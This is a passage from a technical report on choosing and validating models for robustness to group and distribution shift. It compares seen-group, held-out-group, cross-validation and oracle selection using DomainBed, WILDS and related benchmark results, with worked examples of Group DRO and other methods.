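Having many groups adds a bias in the other direction, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. The NICO++ validation set has 25 images for each of up to 360 pairs of class and context. A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent on every pair would score about 54 percent on its worst pair, on average. Model selection would depend heavily on which pair happened to contain difficult images.

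Mussard and colleagues propose selecting the model by its average over the few worst groups instead of by the single worst. In their experiments, this gave better worst-group accuracy on the test set when there were many groups. With very little validation data, selecting by total loss may be safer. In the *ShakyPrepend* (2026) experiments, tuning for worst-group loss improved that loss when data were plentiful, but tuning for total loss was often more reliable when data were scarce.

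The validation set had extremely few images from the rare group in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). For most datasets, Delzer and Bender allowed only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the rare group made up 1 percent of each set. That left two validation images from the group, so its measured accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. They selected models by mean accuracy over four groups, so one of these two images could change the score by 12.5 points.

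Some methods in Delzer and Bender's study did better with inferred group labels than with the true ones. On a synthetic dataset where the two sets of labels were almost identical, one method's average group accuracy on the test set was 79.6 percent with the true labels and 86.8 percent with the inferred ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mainly to the tiny validation groups, which made model selection "inherently unreliable". They argue that earlier evaluations, which had many rare-group examples in their validation sets, overestimate how robust the methods would be in practice.

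### Labelling a small set, or inferring the groups

A common reply is that group labels for a small validation set are often affordable. Delzer and Bender report that, in its developers' tests, Deep Feature Reweighting matched methods such as Group DRO using a balanced labelled set a quarter of the size of the training set, or about 1,200 images for Waterbirds.

Class labels can reduce the number of examples that annotators must check to find rare ones. In the CelebA training data, blond men make up 0.85 percent of all photos but 5.7 percent of the photos of blond people. To find 100 blond men, annotators would have to label the sex of about 11,700 random photos, but only about 1,750 if they used photos already labelled as blond. With 100 examples, the standard error at 80 percent accuracy is 4 percentage points. This approach works only if the evaluator knows which attribute to label and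 enough examples exist, so it would not help in a hospital with only two relevant patients on file.

Several recent methods infer the groups instead. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) train two networks on separate random halves of the training data and encourage both to rely on shortcuts. If a network misclassifies an example outside its own half, the mistake is taken as a sign that the example belongs to a minority group. Bayat and colleagues selected models for their training method both with true validation groups and with inferred ones, and measured worst-group accuracy on the test set with the true groups.

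| Dataset | Selection with true groups | Selection with inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 74.0% | 68.1% |

The inferred groups worked almost as well as the true ones on three datasets, but on CivilComments they lowered the score by 5.9 points. CivilComments has eight identities, so dividing examples by whether a network gets them right or wrong may be too coarse.

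Delzer and Bender had less success with a different technique, which clusters images by the regions that influenced the model's predictions. It gave usable groups for only five of their nine datasets, even after extensive tuning and manual inspection. On one version of Camelyon17, it picked out images with a black bar across them instead of separating the hospitals by colour.

An inferred division can also miss a second shortcut. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that this can happen in training when a dataset has two misleading features that are independent of each other within each class. The same problem affects model selection. Suppose the two features are the background, which agrees with the label in 90 percent of images, and a watermark, which agrees in 80 percent. A network that relies on the background would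 divide the images by whether the background agrees with the label. A model that uses only the watermark would then score 80 percent in every inferred group, although it is wrong on every image where the watermark disagrees with the label.

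## Choosing a model when the test groups are unseen

When every test group also occurs in training, an evaluator can select a model by its worst-group accuracy on validation examples from those groups. Nobody has such examples for an unseen group, such as a hospital that will start using the model next year. Accuracy on other data can guide the choice only if the evaluator assumes something about how the new group relates to the old ones. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a training method incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

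### Four ways to validate

Suppose a team has labelled slides from four hospitals, needs a model for a fifth, and wants to choose among 20 hyperparameter settings.

To build a *seen-group validation set*, the team sets aside some slides from each of the four hospitals. It trains one model per setting on the remaining slides and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the validation set. This lets the team train on data from all four hospitals, but it never tests the candidate models on slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

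A *fixed held-out-group validation set* contains all the slides from one of the four hospitals. The team trains each candidate model on the other three hospitals and keeps the one that performs best on the fourth. This tests each candidate on an unfamiliar hospital, as in deployment, but leaves the fourth hospital's slides out of training. The team could retrain on all four afterwards, but would then have no unfamiliar hospital left for choosing a checkpoint.

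*Leave-one-group-out cross-validation* holds out each hospital in turn. For each setting, the team trains four models, each on three of the four hospitals, tests each model on the hospital left out of its training, and averages the four accuracies. The team then retrains on all four hospitals with the setting that had the highest average.

A *test-group validation set*, or oracle, contains labelled slides from the fifth hospital. Researchers who run a benchmark have these labels and can use them to find out how good the best of the 20 candidates is. A team that had these labels in practice could train on them instead.

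| Validation data | Training runs | Hospitals in final training | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen groups | 20 | 4 | Settings that do best at the old hospitals also do best at a new one |
| Fixed held-out group | 20 | 3 | The held-out and new hospitals favour the same settings |
| Leave-one-group-out | 81 | 4 | All hospitals come from a common distribution, and three training hospitals favour the same settings as four |
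| Test group (oracle) | 20 | 4 | None about other hospitals, but it requires labels from the new one |

Comparisons on a few held-out groups are noisy for the same reason that tests on a few groups are. If the difference in accuracy between two settings has a standard deviation of 5 points across hospitals, the average difference over four hospitals has a standard error of about 2.5 points. With the same standard deviation, the standard error would be about 0.9 points over 32 groups, the number of validation cameras in iWildCam.

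### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, software for comparing training methods on unseen groups. They used seven image datasets and held out each group in turn. For every method and held-out group, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and selected among them in three ways: with seen groups, by leave-one-group-out cross-validation, and with the oracle. They used 80 percent of each group for training or final testing and the other 20 percent for selection. They ran the whole study three times with new settings, splits and initial weights, so their error bars include chance variation in the selection.

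The first version (2020) covers nine methods and 45,900 trained networks, and the published version (2021) covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks. The table shows ERM's average accuracy on the hidden groups in both versions, with and without Colored MNIST.

| Selection | 2020, all seven datasets | 2020, without Colored MNIST | 2021, all seven datasets | 2021, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
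| Seen groups | 67.0% | 69.5% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| Leave-one-group-out | 63.8% | 68.7% | 63.2% | 67.6% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 70.7% | 68.7% | 70.5% |

Seen-group selection beats cross-validation by more than 3 points in both versions, but most of that lead comes from one synthetic dataset, Colored MNIST. Without it, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points in the first version and 1.5 in the published one.

The remaining lead is small but fairly consistent. In the published results without Colored MNIST, seen-group selection did better for thirteen of the fourteen methods, and its average lead over all fourteen was 1.3 points. The fourteen comparisons are not independent, because all the methods share the same datasets and hidden groups. Results for a single dataset can also shift considerably. On Terra Incognita, which has four camera-trap locations, ERM with cross-validation scored 46.2 percent in the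 first version and 41.4 percent in the published one.

The choice of validation data also affects how methods compare. In the published version, CORAL, which penalizes differences between the training groups' feature distributions, beat ERM by 0.9 points with seen-group selection, 1.8 with cross-validation and 0.5 with the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but CORAL's 1.8-point lead with cross-validation is an exception.

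### Why cross-validation fails on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST has three environments, in which colour agrees with the label in 90, 80 and 10 percent of images. Shape predicts the label equally well in all three.

Suppose the 90 percent environment is the test group. Cross-validation trains on the 80 percent environment and validates on the 10 percent one, then does the reverse. A network that learns to rely on colour gets 10 percent right in the first case and 20 percent in the second, while a network that learns nothing gets about 50 percent. Cross-validation therefore favours settings that make the network barely learn. Those settings are a poor choice for the final run, which trains on both environments together. Colour agrees with the label in only 45 percent of the combined images, so a network that trains properly would learn to use shape.

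The same thing happens when the 80 percent environment is the test group. When the 10 percent environment is the test group, relying on colour improves accuracy in both training environments, so both selection methods give about 10 percent test accuracy. If cross-validation leads to guessing in the first two cases, the average accuracy is (50 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 36.7 percent. This is exactly the published figure for ERM, though the match does not prove the explanation.

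The oracle has the opposite effect on this dataset. Colored MNIST was designed for *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), a method for learning features on which the same linear classifier is best in every training group.

| Method and version | Seen groups | Leave-one-group-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2020 | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM, 2020 | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| ERM, 2021 | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
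| IRM, 2021 | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |

In the first version, IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points with oracle selection and trails it by 0.2 points with seen-group selection. Some settings of IRM evidently work well, but choosing settings by accuracy on the training environments does not find them. Both results are useful to a researcher, but only the seen-group result describes what a user of IRM could expect without labels from the test group.

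### What WILDS found

Koh and colleagues selected models in WILDS using held-out groups. They also report ERM results on six of the datasets with models selected on seen groups.

| Dataset and score | Held-out validation groups | Test score, seen-group selection | Test score, held-out-group selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 32 cameras | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 1 hospital | 65.8 | 70.3 |
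| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | Later years | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural correlation | Other countries | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | Other reviewers | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Py150, accuracy on class and method names | Other repositories | 67.9 | 67.9 |

Held-out-group selection was better on three datasets and tied on the other three. None of the three gains is clear on its own. The largest, 4.5 points on Camelyon17, has a standard error of about 2.5 points over ten training runs, which does not include the uncertainty from having only one test hospital. Held-out-group selection also lowered accuracy at the Camelyon17 training hospitals, to 93.2 percent from 98.7 percent with seen-group selection.

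The comparison ignores the fact that seen-group validation frees more groups for training. Koh and colleagues kept the validation groups out of training under both options, but a team that selected on seen groups could have trained on the fourth hospital as well. The results therefore show that held-out groups can be more informative for selection, but not that this benefit outweighs the loss of training data.

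Cross-validation in DomainBed has a different problem because the team chooses the final model's settings using models trained on one fewer group. With three training groups, the final model trains on all three, but each of those models trains on only two.

The similarity of the groups also seems to matter. PACS and VLCS both have four groups, but the PACS groups are different image styles, while the VLCS groups are all photo collections. In the published DomainBed results, seen-group selection beat cross-validation by an average of 2.5 points on PACS and 0.4 on VLCS. On DomainNet, which has six quite different styles, the lead was only 0.2 points. Leaving one group out may matter less when there are more groups, but DomainNet also has far more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

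iWildCam, with 32 validation cameras drawn at random from the same collection as the test cameras, is close to the ideal case for held-out groups. Even there, the gain was only 1.2 points. The choice between these options probably matters less than the large differences on Colored MNIST suggest.

### A warning from Camelyon17

Camelyon17 has a single validation hospital, and results there can point in the wrong direction. Koh and colleagues divided the patches as follows:

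| Set | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 |
| Seen-group validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 |
| Held-out-group validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| Test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 |

Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained four methods ten times each and used the fourth hospital to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints.

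| Method | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

ERM was the worst of the four methods at the validation hospital and the best at the test hospital. A team that selected a method by its score at the validation hospital could have chosen CORAL, which scored 10.8 points lower than ERM at the test hospital. Validating on seen groups would not have helped, because CORAL also had the highest accuracy at the training hospitals.

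CORAL's 1.3-point lead at the validation hospital could easily be chance, since its standard error across training runs is about 1.1 points. Its deficit at the test hospital is more than three times its standard error. More training runs could have shown that the lead was unreliable, but not that CORAL would do worse at the test hospital, because that depends on how the two hospitals differ.

Accuracy also varies across repeated runs of a single method. ERM's standard deviation was 3.1 points at the validation hospital and 6.4 at the test hospital. The spread was smaller at the validation hospital partly because Koh and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint using its data. Some runs did well at both hospitals, but they could not reliably identify those runs from the training and validation data.

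### When seen-group accuracy predicts unseen-group accuracy

Validating on the training groups would be enough to choose a model if accuracy on those groups reliably predicted accuracy on new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new examples from its training distribution against its accuracy on data from a different distribution.

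On many datasets, the points lie close to a line after a *probit* transformation, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve (50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1):

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(seen accuracy) + b

For instance, if a = 0.7 and b = 0, models with 80, 90 and 95 percent accuracy on seen groups would have about 72, 82 and 88 percent on the new data. Accuracy drops for every model, but the ranking stays the same, and model selection depends only on the ranking.

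| Training data and new data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos, newly collected photos of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| FMoW, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

An R² of 1 would mean that accuracy on seen groups perfectly predicts the transformed accuracy on new groups. Camelyon17 results do not follow such a linear relationship. Among models with 95 percent accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50 to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

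Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why lines appear. Each of two classes forms a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ. For the new data, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ becomes γσ. They prove that any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

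|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(seen accuracy)| ≤ (β / γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the shift hardly affects how classifiers rank. The right-hand side is then small, and the points lie near a line with slope α/γ.

The proof fails if the shift is related to what the classifiers have learned. A change of stain at a new hospital could be such a shift, since it would hurt models that rely on colour much more than models that rely on cell shape. The line can also disappear if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues saw this when they added noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

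Even a high R² is of limited use for choosing among good models. The plots include both very weak and strong models, and a wide range of accuracies tends to raise R². A team usually chooses among models whose seen-group accuracies differ by a point or two, so small departures from the line can reverse their ranking on unseen groups.

### When the two trade off

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that models with higher accuracy on seen groups can have lower accuracy on unseen groups (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). They started from ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs.

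In nearly all cases, the versions of a network with higher accuracy at the training hospitals had slightly lower accuracy at the test hospital. Accuracy at the training hospitals varied little, so the pattern is sometimes visible only in enlarged plots. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These layers covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern clearer. In some plots, accuracy at the test hospital first rises with accuracy at the training hospitals and then falls.

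The trade-off is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, the points formed a vertical band, because accuracy was nearly constant at the training hospitals but varied widely at the test hospital. No trade-off was visible. They argue that earlier studies overlooked trade-offs for this reason. For instance, a large study by Wenzel and colleagues compared many architectures and reported no inverse pattern on any dataset.

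A feature that helps on the training groups can mislead on a new one, which can create a trade-off between performance on the two. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature can lower the error on the training distribution while raising it on the new one. On four of five further datasets, they also found, to varying degrees, that better performance on the training distribution went with worse performance on the new one. One of these is Waterbirds, where the test groups all occur in training, so the trade-off is not confined to unseen groups.

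Later work reports similar findings. Naganuma and colleagues searched a wider range of hyperparameters than earlier studies and found more varied relationships between seen-group and unseen-group accuracy than a single line. Ramé and colleagues published plots in which unseen-group accuracy rises and then falls as seen-group accuracy increases.

None of this shows how common trade-offs are, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show that they are unavoidable. On Camelyon17, methods that use additional knowledge of the task have exceeded both the highest seen-group accuracy and the highest test-hospital accuracy from these experiments.

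The two sets of results suggest using seen-group accuracy to discard clearly poor candidates, but not to choose between good ones with similar scores. Selecting strictly by seen-group accuracy also removes evidence of a trade-off with new-group accuracy. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose developers tuned every method for seen-group accuracy, then reported no correlation between seen-group and new-group accuracy. All the methods had scored 98 to 99 percent on seen groups, so there was almost no variation in seen-group accuracy from which to measure a correlation.

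One proposed remedy is to add a second criterion. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, select the model with the lowest value of

0.8 × classification loss + 0.2 × discrepancy between the training groups' features

They compute both terms of the score on a seen-group validation set and exclude models with high or extremely low classification loss. They compare the score with ordinary seen-group accuracy for twelve training methods.

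| Dataset | Methods that improved | Average accuracy, ordinary selection | Average accuracy, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Colored MNIST, hardest test environment | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% |

The combined score helped most methods on each dataset, but on PACS the average fell because the losses were larger than the gains. On Colored MNIST, every method remained far below chance. These results give little reason to prefer the combined score to ordinary seen-group selection.

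### Tuning regularization on held-out groups

Li and colleagues give a more specific, theoretical reason to validate on held-out groups. They argue that a model needs more *regularization* for new groups than for new examples from old groups. Regularization limits how closely a model can fit its training data, for example by penalizing large weights.

The argument follows from the term in their bound that measures the model's flexibility and shrinks only as the number of groups grows. A bound for new examples from the training groups has no such term. A very flexible model can fit peculiarities of the training hospitals that recur in every slide from them. Learning these peculiarities improves the model's score on a seen-group validation set, which contains them too, but doesn't help at a held-out hospital.

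Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the strength of regularization by leave-one-group-out cross-validation when there are few groups, and with a single set of held-out groups when there are many. They report that experiments on DomainBed's datasets support this. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks so that they could control flexibility precisely, because many other factors affect how closely a deep network fits its data.

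This may partly explain why Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who tuned several hyperparameters of whole networks at once with only 20 random settings. Such a coarse search can easily miss the best amount of regularization. But few teams can tune a large network as finely as a linear classifier, so the advantage Li and colleagues found may be hard to obtain in practice.

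They also derive a bound for a single new group. With high probability, its loss is at most

A + √((1 − κ)A / κ)

where A is the bound on the average loss and κ is an additional allowed chance of failure. This expression increases with A, so the amount of regularization that minimizes the bound on the average also minimizes the bound for a single difficult group. One cross-validation could therefore serve both goals. The result concerns the bounds, though, and actual errors need not follow them. Stronger regularization might improve the average over hospitals and still hurt at one of them.

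Li and colleagues describe accuracy on held-out groups as an unbiased estimate of average accuracy on new groups. This holds for a fixed model tested on randomly drawn groups. In cross-validation, each model trains on one group fewer than the final model, so the estimate is usually slightly too low. The best score among many settings tends to be too high.

### Internal and external validation in medicine

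Medical researchers usually use "validation" to mean a final test of a finished model. *Internal validation* tests the model on other patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, which this report calls seen groups. *External validation* tests it on patients from elsewhere, which are unseen groups.

Koh and colleagues describe an independent test set from another hospital as the gold standard in medical applications, and one from a different scanner at the same hospital as a weaker alternative. They note that many studies have neither, because data from several hospitals are hard to obtain. They also cite studies in which models for chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease and COVID-19 detection had good internal results but lost accuracy at new sites.

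One external hospital may not be enough either. On Camelyon17, a study would have reported 84.9 percent for ERM if it had only the fourth hospital, and 70.3 percent if it had only the fifth. The 84.9 percent is also a little too high as an external result, because Koh and colleagues used that hospital to choose the model. A study with two outside hospitals can use one for selection and the other for the final test, but using both for selection leaves no external validation.

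### Tuning on the test set

Using the test groups to choose a model makes the result look better than one could expect in deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers on unseen groups do not explain how the researchers chose hyperparameters, so readers cannot rule out the use of test data.

The effect can be large even if a researcher just picks the best of several runs that differ only in random seed. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, ERM's accuracy averaged 70.3 percent, but the best of ten runs would average about 80 percent if accuracies are normally distributed. A paper that reported only the best run would show a gain of almost 10 points without any change to the method. Koh and colleagues ask researchers to submit results from ten random seeds on this dataset because results vary between runs.

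A method can also appear better than another because it had more access to the test groups. In the first DomainBed results for Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by 18.2 points when IRM uses oracle selection and ERM uses seen-group selection, but IRM has no lead when both use seen-group selection.

Oracle results are still useful for research because they show whether a method has any good settings to find. In the published version of DomainBed, oracle selection raised ERM's average by 2.1 points over seen-group selection. Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita each accounted for about 0.9 points of this gain, so a perfect selection rule would have made little difference on the other five datasets, at least among these 20 settings.

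Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers label oracle results clearly and limit access to the test groups. In DomainBed, oracle selection uses one score for each of the 20 settings, taken after the last training step, so an earlier checkpoint cannot be chosen. This can make oracle results too pessimistic, since the best checkpoint may come earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of labelled test examples instead, but the results varied too much. They also mention adding random noise to each score before the researcher sees it, which makes it harder to tune to the details of one test set.

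### A procedure for choosing

The best option depends on how many groups are available and how well they represent future groups. The evidence does not support exact cut-offs, so the numbers below are rough guides.

1. Set the test groups aside before training, and decide in advance how many times anyone may see their scores.
2. Count the remaining groups at the level that will be new in deployment. Thousands of patches from three hospitals count as three groups if the model is for new hospitals.
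3. Check whether the groups form clusters. If many photo sessions come from a few research institutes and the model is for new institutes, hold out whole institutes.
4. With several dozen similar groups or more, reserve a random set of them for validation. This costs little training data and requires only one training run per setting.
5. With about four to thirty similar groups, use cross-validation by group and retrain on all of them with the best setting. If leaving out one group at a time is too expensive, leave out several.
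6. With two or three groups, or with groups that differ greatly, select on seen groups. Where seen-group scores are too close to separate, prefer stronger regularization. If the budget allows, run cross-validation by group as a check, and look at each held-out group's score as well as the average.
7. With one group, seen-group validation is the only option, and the team has no evidence about how the model will do on a new group.

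In steps 5 and 6, the team should check whether the same settings do well on each held-out group. If a setting beats the others at two hospitals but does much worse than them at a third, its average score won't show that it could also do badly at the next hospital. The team can then choose a setting that is acceptable at all three, or collect data from more hospitals before relying on the choice.

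## How training methods fare on each kind of test

Most robust training methods change how much each training group counts. This can help on a test set with new group proportions, but it can't give weight to a group with no training examples. The published comparisons mostly fit this pattern, although a few methods do improve results on unseen groups, and there is less evidence on those groups than it first appears.

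### Group DRO step by step

Group DRO looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the largest expected loss among the training groups:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

The usual algorithm doesn't train only on the worst group, because that makes training unstable. Instead, it keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η L_g), where η sets how fast the weights react, then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
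2. Adjust θ to reduce Σ_g q_g L_g, the weighted loss.

Suppose a dataset has a common group and a rare group, each with a starting weight of 0.5, and η = 0.5, which is large enough to make the change visible.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 95% | 5% |
| Current loss | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Old weight × exp(0.5 × loss) | 0.553 | 0.911 |
| New weight | 0.38 | 0.62 |

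The rare group now gets 62 percent of the weight in the next adjustment, compared with 5 percent under ERM. If that adjustment changes the losses to 0.3 for the common group and 0.6 for the rare group, their weights become 34 and 66 percent. The rare group's weight keeps growing until the two losses are equal.

Group DRO cannot use the loss on a group that has no training examples. If the groups are hospitals, it concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss, but a new hospital may not resemble that one.

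Group DRO can also fail on seen groups. A large network can memorize the few examples of a rare group, so its training loss on them falls to almost zero while it still misclassifies new ones. According to Delzer and Bender, the method's developers counter this with strong regularization and early stopping. The developers also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training examples and C is a hyperparameter. In the Waterbirds dataset, C = 1 adds 0.13 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

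*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* uses a variant of group DRO that penalizes unequal group weights by (s/2) Σ_g (q_g − 1/G)² for G groups. With two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 1.2, the worst-case weights are 0.5 − 1/(2s) and 0.5 + 1/(2s) when s is at least 1. Setting s = 2 gives 0.25 and 0.75, while a very large s gives nearly equal weights. Increasing s therefore moves the method from group DRO toward simple group balancing.

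### Balancing, retraining and invariance

*Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by a fixed factor, usually one divided by the size of the example's group. *Resampling* draws examples so that every group appears equally often. If only class labels are available, both methods balance classes instead of groups.

*Last-layer retraining* starts from a network trained with ERM. It assumes that the network has already learned useful features but its last layer relies too heavily on misleading ones. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) therefore refits only that layer, on a set with equal numbers from every group. This takes little computation, but the smallest group limits the size of the set. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups has 56 training images, so a balanced set drawn from the training data would contain only 224. Delzer and Bender note that neither DFR nor Group DRO can be applied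 if a group is empty.

Invariance penalties have a different aim, which is to make the network's features behave in the same way in every training group, in the hope that they will do so in new groups too. CORAL minimizes

average loss + λ × average over pairs of groups of (‖μ_g − μ_h‖² + ‖C_g − C_h‖²)

where μ_g and C_g are the mean and covariance of the features in group g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. IRM adds a penalty when different groups need different last layers.

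CORAL and IRM can penalize different features. Suppose one hospital's slides are darker than another's, but darkness is equally good evidence of tumour at both. CORAL penalizes a feature that measures darkness because its mean differs between the hospitals, but IRM does not. If darkness had the same distribution at both hospitals but indicated tumour at one and healthy tissue at the other, only IRM would penalize the feature.

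### The WILDS comparison

Koh and colleagues compared Group DRO, CORAL and IRM with ERM on the WILDS datasets. Each dataset has its own metric, such as macro F1 for iWildCam and worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, and higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Test groups | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Seen | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| iWildCam | Unseen | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
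| Camelyon17 | Unseen | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Unseen | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Unseen | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Unseen | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| FMoW | Hybrid | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Hybrid | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Hybrid | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Hybrid | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

On CivilComments, Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 14 points to 70.0 percent, which is still 22 points below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2 percent. Most of the gain doesn't require the identity labels, since giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight reaches 69.2 percent. The remaining 0.8 points are well within the variation between training runs.

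Koh and colleagues' implementation of CORAL and IRM also upsamples the rare group, and they attribute both methods' gains on this dataset to the upsampling. The CivilComments row therefore provides no evidence that an invariance penalty helps with rare groups.

ERM scores higher than the other method in 24 of the 25 comparisons on the nine datasets with unseen groups. Some of the differences are too small to matter, such as Group DRO's 0.5-point deficit on Amazon. The exception is CORAL's 1.8-point lead on iWildCam. That lead is larger than variation between runs would usually produce, but the best of 25 comparisons will tend to look good by chance. In DomainBed, too, no method was clearly ahead of ERM on unseen groups.

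Group DRO's fall from 31.0 to 23.9 on iWildCam may reflect how it treats small groups. Common versions of the algorithm draw training groups with equal probability, so a camera with a single photo would be drawn as often as one with 8,494, and the model would train on that one photo repeatedly.

Group DRO did no better than ERM on the hybrid tests FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon, although all three use scores that focus on poorly served groups, which might be expected to favor it. WILDS has only one dataset where the test set changes just the group proportions, which is not enough to judge how consistently these methods help on seen groups.

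### Twenty methods and four types of shift

Yang and colleagues provide much more evidence on seen groups. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best with the validation set and reran it with three random seeds. In their main comparison, the methods received class labels but no other group labels. For instance, Group DRO therefore minimized the loss on the worst class.

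They also tested which part of a network benefits from balanced data. They trained the feature layers and the final classifier separately, each on either ordinary or balanced data, and grouped the datasets by their main type of shift. In a spurious correlation, an attribute appears with a label more often in training than in the test, as water does with waterbirds. In attribute imbalance, some attribute values are rare in training.

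| Dominant shift | Change from balancing the features | Change from balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The figures are changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points. The two large gains are on seen groups, but the change for attribute imbalance is zero, so seen groups do not guarantee a gain. The method must also correct the specific imbalance in the data. For example, if every class has few night photos, weighting the classes equally does not help with night photos.

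Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, where precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model detects 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and another detects 85 with 150 false alarms. From the first model to the second, the lower of the two class accuracies rises from 50 to 83 percent, but the precision of a positive result falls from 71 to 36 percent.

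### How strong is the result for unseen attributes?

Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods have made no progress on unseen attributes. They base this on a change of −0.4 points across only three datasets: NICO++, Living17 and ImageNetBG, which changes the backgrounds of ImageNet photos. The table below shows worst-group accuracy on these and on three seen-group datasets. "Classifier retraining" refits the last layer on class-balanced training data.

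| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 76.8 | 35.0 | 27.7 |
| Reweighting classes | 71.9 | 69.6 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 38.0 | 26.3 |

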